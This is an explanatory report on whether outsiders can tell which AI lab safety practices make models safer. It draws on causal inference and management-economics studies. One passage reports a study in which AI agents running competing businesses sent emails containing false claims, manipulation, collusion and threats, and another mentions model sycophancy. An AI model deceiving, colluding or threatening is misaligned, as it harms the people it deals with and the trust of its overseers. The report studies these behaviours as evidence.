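# Can outsiders infer which AI lab safety practices make models safer?

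## What the question asks and what an outsider can see

The companies that develop the most capable AI models (labs) try to make those models safe in different ways. Some filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, some put an automatic screen between the model and its users, and some promise to hold back a model that does too well on tests of weapons knowledge. Most do several of these. In this report, a practice is something a lab does repeatedly and could stop doing. Regulators, auditors and journalists would like to know which practices work, but nearly all of them are outsiders, with no access to a lab's internal records, training runs or unreleased models. They must reason from what the lab publishes and how its released models behave.

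Suppose an outsider writes, "This lab's models are safer because it filters its training data." This is true only if the lab does filter its data and its models do behave more safely than other labs' models. Both take work to establish, but they concern things that exist. Because the claim is causal, it is also true only if the same lab would have produced less safe models had it not filtered the data but done everything else the same. Nobody built those models, and EGAP's guide to research design, *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, accordingly describes a causal claim as a statement about what didn't happen.

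### From practice to score

A practice reaches a published number in several steps. It changes some decision about training or deployment, the decision changes the model or the product around it, and then somebody runs a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule, meant to measure unsafe behaviour. For data filtering the chain looks like this:

| Step | Example | What an outsider can see |
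|---|---|---|
| Practice | The lab has a rule that certain virology papers stay out of the training data | Often a few sentences in a published document |
| Decision | Staff choose a filter, set its strictness and remove some share of the text | Almost nothing |
| Model | The trained model knows less about dangerous viruses | Its answers to prompts, if the lab releases it |
| Score | The model gives less help on a test about biological weapons | The number, usually for the finished product only |

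So the two ends of the chain are partly public and the middle is mostly private. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists what developers know but seldom disclose in full: their training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or security, but outsiders still can't trace a practice to the model it supposedly changed.

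Even the first row needs care, because a published framework shows only that a lab has written one. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins and Saeri, 2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's framework for handling severe risks by what they demand, encourage or merely allow. It concludes that the framework guarantees no mitigation practice and leaves the chief executive free to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities. An analyst who records such a framework as a practice has introduced an error before examining any models.

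The last row also has a gap, because not all labs publish scores from both before and after their safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that Alibaba gave only basic results for Qwen-2.5, all from after its safety measures, and that DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

### The target effect

Take two invented labs. Lab A follows some practice, and its model scores 90 out of 100 on a safety benchmark. Lab B does not follow it, and its model scores 80. It is tempting to say that the practice is worth 10 points. But suppose A's model would have scored 88 without it. Then:

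90 − 80 = (90 − 88) + (88 − 80) = 2 + 8

The target effect is the difference between a model's safety with a practice and the safety of the same lab's model without it, which here is 2 points. Lab A would have led by the other 8 points anyway. An outsider sees the scores of 90 and 80 but not the 88 that Lab A's model would have scored without the practice, and can't work it out from the 10-point gap. If that score had been 93, the practice would have made the model 3 points less safe, and Lab A would still have been 10 points ahead.

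The statistician Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), defined the effect of a treatment $t$ on a unit $u$, relative to an alternative $c$, as $Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$, the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome the same unit would have had with the alternative. Nobody can observe both outcomes, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Because the alternative is part of the definition, "testing before release makes models safer" has no definite meaning until someone adds "than no testing" or "than testing afterwards". Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask every quantitative study to state its target quantity in this way, in terms that exist outside any statistical model. The effect of Lab A filtering its data can be defined like this because the lab could stop filtering, but the effect of being Lab A cannot, because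 there is no version of Lab A that is not Lab A.

A might have been ahead anyway because of selection. Labs choose their practices, so those that adopt one differ from those that don't even before the practice has any effect. A confounder is a factor that influences both which practices a lab adopts and how its models score on safety. A large safety team could be one, since its members would push for data filtering and also improve the model in many other ways.

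Selection can also make a helpful practice look harmful. As EGAP points out, people who take cough medicine cough more than people who don't, though the medicine presumably helps. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Since the extra safeguards went to models with especially worrying capabilities, a naive comparison of models with and without them could make the safeguards appear to increase risk.

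A mediator, by contrast, is a variable through which the practice affects the score. If testing uncovers a weakness and the lab responds with more safety training, that training is a mediator. The distinction matters when adjusting the figures. Comparing labs with equally large safety teams removes a confounder, but comparing only labs that did the same amount of extra training removes part of the testing's effect, because the testing worked through that training. Outsiders often can't tell whether a given variable is a confounder or a mediator.

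Establishing each link of the chain separately is also not enough. EGAP warns that even if each link holds on average, the first step may not affect the final outcome. For example, testing might prompt extra training only at cautious labs, while extra training raises scores only at careless labs, whose models have more room to improve. Each link would then hold on average, but testing would not raise any model's score.

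An outsider needs an identification strategy, which is a comparison together with the assumptions that let someone read a difference in the data as a causal effect. *Identification Analysis & Strategy*, a textbook page that follows the political scientist Luke Keele, treats the research design and its assumptions as inseparable. In the example, the design is a comparison of Lab A with Lab B, and it relies on the false assumption that A would have scored 80 without the practice.

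Holland describes two ways round the missing number, and both rest on untestable assumptions. One is to average over many units, some with the treatment and some without, which is hard with so few labs. The other is to take one unit and assume that it stays the same between trials, as people do with a light switch. Holland contrasts this with a child's year of arithmetic lessons, because nobody can give the same child the same year twice. An output filter is like the light switch, since a lab can turn it off and on around one unchanged model and run the same prompts each time. If the model's inner workings are private, only the lab can do this. Data filtering is closer to the arithmetic lessons. A lab could in principle repeat a full training run without it, but a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

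### Four kinds of practice

Whether a benchmark can detect a target effect depends on what the practice changes. Data filtering changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. Alignment training, in which a lab rewards the model for answers that people judge helpful and harmless, also changes the weights. Prompting the model tests those weights, so a benchmark on the relevant behaviour can detect the effects of such practices directly.

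Other practices change the deployed system but not the model's weights. Labs run classifiers that block harmful requests or answers, and they write system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. Benchmarks can also measure the effects of these practices, provided that the tester reaches the model by the same route as its users. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that how well answers were grounded in citations differed substantially between interfaces, and warns that a test through one interface, scored mainly on accuracy, can miss variation that matters for safety. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts can't measure some practices at all, such as closing the accounts of users whom labs catch in criminal activity.

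The release decision is harder to observe. By December 2025 twelve labs had published policies on how they would test for severe risks and what they would do if they found them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports that all twelve describe safeguards for deployment, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities does not change the model. If the lab fixes a problem the test found, it does so by changing the weights or the deployed system, and an outsider will probably credit the improvement to that change rather than to the test. If the lab withholds the model, the public never scores it. For example, if a lab has five models that would score 92, 88, 85, 70 and 60 and withholds the last two, the average score of the models outsiders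 can test rises from 79 to about 88, although no model has become safer. A policy whose thresholds no model has yet crossed also has no effect on scores, however useful it may be once a model crosses one.

Practices that act on the organisation barely affect benchmark scores. Eleven of the twelve policies cover the security of model weights, but a stolen copy of a model gives the same answers as the original, so the model scores the same whether its security is excellent or dreadful. Protecting whistleblowers might well improve models over some years by changing what managers are willing to risk, but the effect would pass through a long series of other decisions. Benchmarks are the wrong way to measure such rules, so a flat score is no evidence that the rules are useless.

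### Three questions that are easy to merge

People often confuse the answers to three questions: which lab has the safest model, whether labs differ consistently, and which practice causes the difference. The evidence for these answers varies considerably in quality.

How models rank on safety depends heavily on the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. For the 11 models with complete results, agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was near zero on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Calling a model the safest may therefore mean little more than that it ranked first on a particular test.

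Consistency between labs looks better in one study and worse in others. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) gave 18 models from six developers short scenarios with a blank to fill, and scored their choices on behaviours such as flattering the user or treating unequal evidence as equal. On the 14 behaviours where one end of the scale is plainly a failing, the rankings of five labs agreed fairly well (Kendall's W = 0.527, or an average correlation of about 0.49 between the rankings on any two behaviours). Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14, and Meta came last on 10. However, the 14 behaviours overlap, since five are forms of sycophancy and one appears twice with its scale reversed. Models from the same lab also varied about as much as the labs did. Without one small Meta model, Meta moves from fifth to third on two of the behaviours.

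*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) found no such order. The study examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses through a simulated year, and classed 12.6% as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%. The averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points, compared with 10.04 points among models from the same lab. Some of the spread within labs is noise, since one model sent only 21 emails. Even so, with three to five models per lab and that much variation among them, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points between the lab averages, so the observed 2.17 is not evidence of a difference between labs.

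*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares how models reason about their choices. Models from different labs were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same lab, but the ratio fell to 1.0 when Anthropic's models were excluded. One lab may have a recognisable style while the others do not, which would partly reconcile the conflicting findings. Either way, knowing which lab made a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

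None of this shows which practices make models safer. Comparing labs combines the effects of their data, model design, training methods and product settings, and Bosnjakovic says explicitly that the results warrant no causal claim about alignment policy. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), another behavioural benchmark, does not compare training methods and leaves their effects to future work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve labs' policies against 65 criteria, leaves open whether a practice that works at one lab would work at another. A comparison of labs will also miss a practice that works if every lab has adopted it, because the practice then produces no difference between them.

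### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

Bengio and colleagues write that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". They say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to judge how much current practices reduce risk or how consistently labs carry them out. They also call the effectiveness of the labs' published safety frameworks uncertain. Few outsiders have assessed whether labs comply with these frameworks, and no standardised external audit exists. They consider it too early to assess in detail the effects of the new transparency laws in the European Union, South Korea and California.

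They are more confident about some technical safeguards. They say that filtering training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities, and that filtering a model's inputs and outputs is very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past these filters. Both practices act on the weights or the deployed system, so a researcher can compare a model with the safeguard to one without it. They may be more confident in these safeguards as much because they are easier to test as because they work better than rules about release or security.

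## How management researchers moved from correlation to cause

Economists who study factories had the same problem long before anyone tried to compare AI labs. Well-managed firms are on average more productive and profitable than badly managed ones, but this does not show that good management is the cause. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, an article from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, notes that profitable firms may instead find good practices easier to adopt. A firm with money to spare can pay for training and careful record-keeping, much as a rich lab can pay for a large safety team.

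Economists have used several strategies to address this objection. The weakest is to measure management carefully and compare thousands of firms. Following the same production line while its practices change is stronger, and randomly choosing which firms get help with their management is stronger still.

### Scoring firms without knowing how they perform

Early research on management relied heavily on case studies. Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) point out in *World Management Survey at 18* that these are hard to generalise from, because each typically covers one company chosen for a particular reason. The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, with several co-authors, built the World Management Survey to collect comparable data on many organisations. By 2021 it covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in about 35 countries.

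The halo effect can distort ratings of a company's management, because people who know that a company is doing well tend to think well of everything else about it. Rosenzweig (2007) gives the example of Cisco. When the technology bubble burst, commentators suddenly derided the company for a flawed strategy, sloppy acquisitions and poor customer relations, although it had hardly changed. Rosenzweig argues that ideas such as leadership and corporate culture are vague, so people judge them by something that seems concrete, usually the financial results.

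The same thing happens to people judging their own work. The American Management Association's *Blinded by the Halo Effect* describes an experiment in which some groups heard that they had done well at a task and others that they had done poorly. The second set then reported poor communication and a lack of cohesion and motivation. A survey comparing the groups' answers about teamwork with their supposed results would have shown a strong but worthless link between teamwork and performance. An analyst who writes about a lab's "safety culture" after seeing its models at the top of a benchmark can make the same mistake.

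The survey guards against bias mainly by withholding information from both interviewers and managers. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016) explain in *International Data on Measuring Management Practices* that interviewers received only a company's name, telephone number and industry, and nothing about its performance. The plant managers they called did not know they were being scored. In manufacturing, interviewers scored 18 practices from 1 to 5, covering how a plant runs its operations, monitors its work, sets targets, and rewards or retrains its staff.

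Interviewers asked open questions so that managers could not guess which answers would score well. To assess monitoring, for example, they asked what measures the manager used to track performance, and then whether a visitor walking round the factory could tell how each person was doing. A plant scored 1 if its tracking was ad hoc and did not show whether it was meeting its overall objectives, and 5 if it tracked performance continuously and communicated the results to all staff. Each interview took about 45 minutes, and about 40% of the firms the researchers approached took part, a high rate for a business survey.

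Blinding was easier because the sampled firms had 50 to 5,000 workers, and an interviewer would have heard of few of them. Anyone qualified to score the practices of OpenAI or Google would already know something about how their models perform.

The scores were still noisy. To see how noisy, the team interviewed 222 firms a second time, with a different interviewer and a different plant manager, and found a correlation of 0.51 between the two scores. If every score is the firm's true quality plus an independent error, then this correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality:

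correlation = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error) ≈ 0.5

So about half of the variation was error. Random error of this kind makes a relationship look weaker than it is. If one extra point of true quality went with 10% higher productivity, a simple regression on the noisy score would show about 5%. The halo effect is more dangerous because its errors are correlated with performance, so they can produce a relationship where none exists.

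Each interview cost $400 to $500, so the researchers also worked with the US Census Bureau on a cheaper questionnaire with fixed answers. The law required manufacturers to complete it, and about 80% did. Each response cost roughly $35. When two managers at the same plant filled it in, their scores correlated at about 0.5, so fixed answers did not remove the noise either. Research teams have since worked with statistical agencies, central banks and other bodies to run comparable surveys around the world (Scur et al., 2024).

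In the data that Scur and colleagues present, firms with higher management scores have higher productivity, profits, growth, exports, research spending and patent counts. The relationship between management and performance holds across many statistical specifications. But most studies that use the survey are not experiments, and Scur and colleagues acknowledge that omitted variables and reverse causality remain possible. Blind interviews prevent a firm's success from biasing its score, but successful firms may still score higher because they can afford better management.

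The survey also provides little evidence about individual practices, because firms that score well on one tend to score well on all of them. In a statistical analysis of the 18 manufacturing scores, one general factor accounted for most of the variation. The scores are therefore useful for measuring "good management" as a whole, but they make it hard to tell whether tracking defects helps more than paying bonuses. An outsider studying AI labs would have the same difficulty if the labs that filter their data were also the ones that test most thoroughly before release.

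### Better practices or better workers

Well-managed firms may simply have better workers. Bender, Bloom, Card, Van Reenen and Wolter (2018), in *Management Practices, Workforce Selection, and Productivity*, tested this by matching the survey scores of German manufacturers with their employees' earnings histories. Because people change jobs, researchers can use these histories to separate the pay that follows a person between jobs from the pay that depends on the employer. The study used the first part as a measure of ability.

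Better-managed firms did recruit and keep more able people, and the difference mattered most among the highest-paid staff, whom the authors take to be mostly managers. Together, these firms' selection of workers and higher pay explained just under 30% of the link between management and productivity. The other 70% or so may come from the practices themselves or from something else the authors did not measure.

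The 30% should be subtracted from the effect of management if ability is a confounder but not if it is a mediator. Able people may join a firm because it is well run, which would make ability a mediator, or they may have been there first and introduced the good practices, which would make it a confounder.

The order of events is clear in Edward Lazear's study of the windscreen installer Safelite, which Ichniowski and Shaw (2009) recount in *Insider Econometrics*. Safelite switched from paying its installers by the hour to paying them for each windscreen they fitted. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the gain came from existing workers fitting more windscreens, and about half came from turnover, as faster workers replaced slower ones. The change in pay caused that turnover, so a researcher who controlled for worker quality would have missed about half of the effect.

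*What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2019) used the census questionnaire to study about 35,000 American manufacturing plants, and found that 40% of the variation in management was between plants of the same firm. A single score for each company would miss this variation. Plants of the same company also share an owner, a brand and a source of money, so comparing them removes several confounders. The same may apply to labs, since models from the same lab varied about as much as the labs did in Bosnjakovic's behavioural tests. If a lab applies a practice to its flagship model but not to a smaller one, recording only that the lab follows the practice hides a potentially useful comparison.

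### The same steel line before and after

Researchers who survey thousands of firms can't measure every difference between, say, a brewery and a car-parts maker. In *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity*, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1997) avoided such comparisons by studying only steel finishing lines. A finishing line unrolls a coil of thin sheet steel, treats it and rolls it up again, usually with seven or eight operators. They sampled 36 lines owned by 17 companies.

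*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) describes the data in detail. The researchers spent one to three days at each plant, where they toured the lines and interviewed managers, workers and union representatives. They also checked personnel files and union contracts. They measured performance by uptime, the percentage of scheduled time that a line was running, which averaged 91.9% over 2,190 monthly observations. Unlike the survey interviewers, they knew how the lines performed, but blinding was less necessary because whether a line is running is a matter of fact, as were most of the practices, such as whether operators had received off-the-job training.

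They sorted the lines into four groups by their practices. Traditional lines had narrow job descriptions, close supervision and none of the newer practices. Lines at the other extreme had all of them: careful hiring, incentive pay, active problem-solving teams, job rotation, job security, training, and regular communication between managers and workers. The estimated gains in uptime over the traditional lines were as follows.

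| Practices on the line | Gain when comparing different lines | Gain when comparing each line with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and formal teams, with little participation | 2.4 points | 2.5 points |
| Many of the newer practices, usually including training and active teams | 3.6 points | 3.5 points |
| All of the newer practices | 6.2 points | No estimate |

The middle column already adjusts for the age of each line, its machinery, its maintenance schedule and the quality of its steel. It can't adjust for anything the researchers failed to measure. The right-hand column uses fixed effects, a method that gives every line its own constant:

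uptime of line *i* in month *t* = *aᵢ* + *b* × *Dᵢₜ* + controls + error

Here *Dᵢₜ* is 1 if line *i* has the new practices in month *t* and 0 otherwise. The constant *aᵢ* accounts for everything about the line that stays the same throughout, measured or not, such as its location or original design. The estimate of *b*, the effect of the practices, therefore comes from how uptime changes when a line changes its practices.

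Suppose one line never adopts the practices and runs 87% of the time, another has them from the start and runs 95% of the time, and a third adopts them halfway through and rises from 88% to 90.5%. Comparing the first two suggests a gain of 8 points, but some of that may be due to better equipment. A fixed-effects estimate excludes that gap and uses the third line's 2.5-point rise, adjusted for any trends the controls capture.

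The estimates in the two columns are almost identical for the two intermediate groups, which is good evidence that permanent differences between lines did not cause those gains. However, no line switched to the full set of practices during the study, so the most impressive figure, 6.2 points, comes only from comparing different lines. The sample is also smaller than the figure of 2,190 observations suggests. The 36 lines went through a total of 54 combinations of practices, or about 18 changes, and the fixed-effects estimates depend on the changes that moved a line from one group to another.

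Fixed effects also fail when something else changes at the same time as the practice. Ichniowski and Shaw argue that this did not happen, since the lines kept the same workers and equipment, and site visits found no other change that could explain the gains. But they also report that old lines tended to adopt the new practices under threat of closure, often when new managers had just arrived. Workers who fear their plant will close may well work harder under any personnel policy, and a new manager may make many improvements that researchers don't record. The site visits make these explanations less likely but don't rule them out.

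In an earlier version of the steel study, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) also report that adopting a coherent set of practices raised productivity substantially, while adopting single practices in isolation had no effect. Some possible reasons come from economic theory. Workers on a problem-solving team may not share a faster method if they think a colleague would lose their job because of it, so the team works better when jobs are secure. A group bonus tempts each member to let the others do the work, so it works better alongside careful hiring and regular meetings, where members can monitor one another.

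If safety practices behave this way, there may be no useful answer to what each one contributes separately. Testing a model before release might achieve a great deal at a lab where somebody has the authority to delay the release, but nothing at a lab where nobody does. An outsider who averaged over both labs would wrongly conclude that testing helps a little at each.

### Why some firms adopt and others do not

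The steel researchers estimated that moving from the traditional practices to the full set was worth about $173,000 a month to a line. Yet in January 1992 only 11% of the lines had the full set. Either most steel companies were passing up a lot of money, or the practices would not have paid off for them. The uptime estimates alone aren't enough to tell which, and anyone who wants to recommend the practices to every company needs to know.

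Ichniowski and Shaw use the term "insider econometrics" for research that combines detailed data on workers or production units with the knowledge of people inside the firms. These insiders help choose the right measure of performance, identify what else affects it, and explain why one site adopted a practice and another did not. Their two studies of steel show how much that explanation can matter.

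The cost of switching seemed to keep older finishing lines from adopting the new practices. New lines often started with the practices, but the only old lines to adopt them had shut down temporarily and restarted under new owners. Workers and supervisors on lines that had run continuously for decades were used to the old ways, and changing those habits would have been expensive. The paper therefore argues that these lines would have gained as much uptime as the others if they had adopted the practices.

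A study of 34 production lines in minimills, which melt scrap and turn it into bars and beams, came to the opposite conclusion about problem-solving teams. About 10% of the lines had such teams at the start, and about half had them roughly five years later. All the lines with the most complex products adopted teams, compared with only 23% of those with the simplest, and teams raised productivity more on the complex lines. A line that makes plain reinforcing bars has fewer problems to solve, so its managers apparently had less use for teams rather than having overlooked a good idea.

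In both studies, the establishments that adopted the practices and those that didn't looked alike on paper, with the same machinery and similar workers. The authors found the difference only by going inside the mills, and they warn that an outside researcher is unlikely to know why some establishments adopt a practice and others don't.

Suppose that half of all firms adopt a practice and gain 6 points from it, and that the other half would have gained only 1 point. A perfect study of the adopters would correctly find that they gained 6 points. But if a regulator made the practice compulsory, the other firms would gain only 1 point, and the average gain across all firms would be 3.5. Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2004), in *Using "Insider Econometrics" to Study Productivity*, separate the average effect on all firms from the effect on likely adopters. They consider the average effect hard to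 estimate from any data without an experiment, and add that firms rarely offer natural experiments.

An AI lab's reasons for adopting a safety practice are at least as hard to see from outside as a mill's reasons for adopting a management practice. A lab might add a filter for questions about biology because its new model is unusually capable, because a large customer insisted, or because it had already built most of the filter for another purpose. Each reason would bias a comparison with other labs differently, and a press release announcing the filter may not give the real one. Interviews with current and former staff are probably the closest a journalist or an auditor can get to the direct observation possible in a mill.

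Insiders can also show researchers where to expect an effect. Bartel and colleagues visited five plants that make industrial valves and then designed a survey for the whole industry. They asked how long a plant's main product spent in each stage of machining, rather than asking only about total output. Plants that had installed automatic inspection sensors cut their inspection time by about a third more than plants that had not. Plants that needed fewer machines for the product than before, because the machines had become more capable, cut their setup time. Each technology helped only in its own stage. When the researchers used standard census data on the same industry, they found no significant effect of capital on output.

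Evidence that a practice works is more convincing when only the outcomes it should affect improve, because a general improvement could have many causes. If a lab filters virology papers out of its training data and its next model knows less about dangerous viruses but as much as ever about chemistry, the filter is a plausible explanation. If the model does better on every safety test, the filter probably isn't the main reason.

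### Letting chance choose the firms

Researchers can measure a practice's effect without knowing why firms adopt it if they choose at random which firms get help adopting it. In 2008, a group including Bloom recruited 17 large textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants in total, and randomly picked 11 of the firms to receive free help from an international consulting company. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. Many of their factories were dirty and disorganised, and on average 19% of the workforce spent its time checking and mending defective cloth.

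The consultants first spent about a month at each plant in both groups, assessing its management, setting up measurements of output and quality, and recommending changes. For the next four months they helped only the 11 chosen firms make those changes. They concentrated on 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as keeping the floor tidy, recording each defect by type, reviewing those records daily, and paying workers and managers partly by results.

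Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* (2013) that productivity rose by 17% in the first year. According to IPA, quality defects fell by roughly half, output rose by 9.4%, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. Within three years, the firms that received the help had also opened more new plants than the others.

The main reason the firms had not adopted these practices earlier was that owners had often never heard of the less common ones and doubted that simple ones, such as counting defects, would raise profits. Competition had not driven the badly managed firms out of business either. The researchers think this was because senior managers had limited time, which kept well-run firms from expanding at the others' expense. A practice may therefore be valuable even if successful companies do without it.

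Because a lottery chose the 11 firms, they were no more likely than the other six to be rich, ambitious or well connected. With only 17 firms, the 11 could still have done better by chance. But there are 12,376 ways to choose 11 firms from 17, and if the consulting had done nothing, the lottery would have had only a one in 12,376 chance of picking the group with the largest gain. That makes it possible to distinguish a real effect from a fluke. If there had been six firms and three had received help, there would have been only 20 ways to choose them, so even the most favourable result would come up by chance one time in 20.

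A larger sample would not fix the experiment's other limits. It tested 38 practices as a package, together with months of attention from consultants, so researchers can't tell from it which of them mattered. The comparison firms also received an assessment and a list of recommendations, so the alternative, in Holland's terms, was advice without help carrying it out. The 17% is the effect of adding that help. The effect compared with no consulting at all might have been larger.

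*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports what researchers found when they returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they still used far more of them than the comparison plants did. The firms often blamed the losses on managers leaving and directors not having enough time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms.

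Both findings are relevant to AI labs. A record of the practices a lab announced in a given year may soon be out of date, especially if the people responsible for them have left. And if a practice spreads from an adopter to the units it is compared with, the measured difference shrinks even though the practice works as well as before. In the Indian case, practices spread mainly within firms, so comparing whole firms avoided most of this problem. Comparing whole AI labs might not, because researchers who move between labs may take their methods with them.

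The experiment also provides a check on the weaker methods. Scur and colleagues write that an increase of one standard deviation in management quality raised productivity by about 10% in the experiment, which is similar to the estimate from the survey correlations. So the correlations seem to have been roughly right. Some of that agreement may be luck, since measurement error lowers the survey estimates while confounding probably raises them, and the two could partly cancel. Nobody could have known this before the experiment, and there is no comparable experiment for checking the correlations between AI labs' practices and their safety scores.

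### What these designs needed

An AI company would be very unlikely to choose at random how it tests its flagship model. Governments can sometimes randomize where researchers can't, for instance by choosing at random which workplaces their safety inspectors visit. For the other designs, Shaw (2009), in a research summary also called *Insider Econometrics*, explains that the units should be as alike as possible, so that the comparison is fair, but must differ in the practice, or there is nothing to compare. Steel finishing lines happened to meet both conditions. Frontier AI meets them only in part, and successive models from one lab, or one model with a safeguard on and off, usually come closer than any two labs do.

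| What the design needed | How management researchers got it | Does frontier AI offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many units | More than 13,000 firms in the survey, 36 steel lines, 17 Indian textile firms | No. Only twelve labs had published policies on severe risks by December 2025. |
| A common process | One type of steel line; weaving firms in one region | Partly. Labs build similar kinds of model, but with different data, methods and products, and they keep most of the details private. |
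| A blind measure | Interviewers who did not know a firm's performance, and managers who did not know about the scoring | Partly. A grader can judge answers without knowing which model wrote them. Someone who scores a famous lab's practices already knows its reputation, and labs write their policies knowing that outsiders will judge them. |
| Variation in adoption | Steel lines that changed their practices at different times; a lottery among the Indian firms | Partly. Practices differ between labs and over time, but labs choose them and may change several at once. |
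| Knowledge of why some units adopt | Plant visits, interviews and internal records | Rarely. Outsiders depend mostly on what labs and their staff choose to tell them. |

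## Measuring what labs do

The steel researchers visited the mills and read the files, so they knew which finishing lines had problem-solving teams and from which month. Studying AI labs in the same way requires a similar record of which practices each lab used for each model. Published ratings mostly give each lab an overall grade instead. A grade may be enough to put pressure on a lab, but it is a poor candidate for a cause of safer models, because a lab can't change its grade directly, only the practices behind it.

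### Turning a practice into a variable

A practice has to be defined narrowly enough that two people looking at the same evidence would agree on whether a lab follows it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. One indicator, whether a company protects children, was too broad. Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. "Tests for dangerous capabilities" is also too broad, and could be replaced with "People outside the lab tested this model for help with biological weapons before its release".

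Dating a practice is also difficult. Outsiders usually know when a lab published a policy, but the lab may have acted on it well before or after that. A practice can also end without an announcement. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, give the example of Anthropic, which in 2022 described letting testers search freely for failures. If its current framework does not mention this, the work may have been an experiment that the lab later dropped. Labs also revise their policies. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds that the final version of August 2025 left out. Attaching each entry to a model rather than to a lab is safest, since a filter introduced in March can't have affected a model that finished training in February.

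The analyst then grades the intensity of each practice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes six tiers for judging a lab's policy, and Stelling and colleagues use seven steps from 0% to 100%, scoring "we may consider" lower than "we will". These scales measure how good or firm a promise is. For studying effects, it would be more useful to measure the work itself, such as how many days outside testers had with the model or what share of the text a filter removed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that labs state when and how often they plan to run tests, so an analyst could at least compare the promised frequency with the tests reported for each model.

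The analyst also records the source of each entry, since a lab's own document mainly shows what it promised. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately published, excluding leaks and press reports. They considered this fairer to the companies, but it can miss broken promises that a company doesn't disclose.

The last step is to record "unknown" separately from "no". Wang and colleagues scored both as zero. For example, only one of the 16 companies, Anthropic, had publicly described a programme for detecting insider threats to its model weights. The other 15 might have such programmes and prefer not to discuss them, so the adoption rate could be anywhere from 6% to 100%. "Not applicable" also needs its own code. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them.

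One entry, based on a case that Stelling and colleagues report, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | Publishes safety-test results when it releases a model |
| Lab and model | xAI, Grok 4 |
| Promised | Yes, in its safety framework |
| Done | No. The model came out without a model card, the document in which labs usually report such results. |
| Intensity | 0 for this release |
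| Source | Outside researchers who compared the framework with the release |
| Unknown | Which tests xAI ran and kept to itself |

A dataset that recorded only the promise would have xAI down as an adopter.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known measure of what labs do is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. For the July edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains that matched their expertise. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28)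 and Google DeepMind (2.01). Mistral came last with 0.33.

The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought most important. This is a reasonable way to use experts, but it makes the grades hard to interpret as data. Two reviewers might both give a C for governance, one because of a weak whistleblowing policy and the other because of the company's legal structure. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. The overall score gives the six domains equal weight, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

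Those 37 indicators also measure different kinds of things. Some concern conduct, such as whether outside experts could test a model before its release, while others concern documents or opinions, such as whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The domain on current harms includes the models' results on safety benchmarks, so anyone who correlated the overall grade with benchmark scores would partly be correlating the benchmarks with themselves. The institute says that the ratings of Alibaba and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with no published safety framework, largely reflect Chinese regulation. An analyst who wants to know what labs choose to do would have to remove the effect of regulation.

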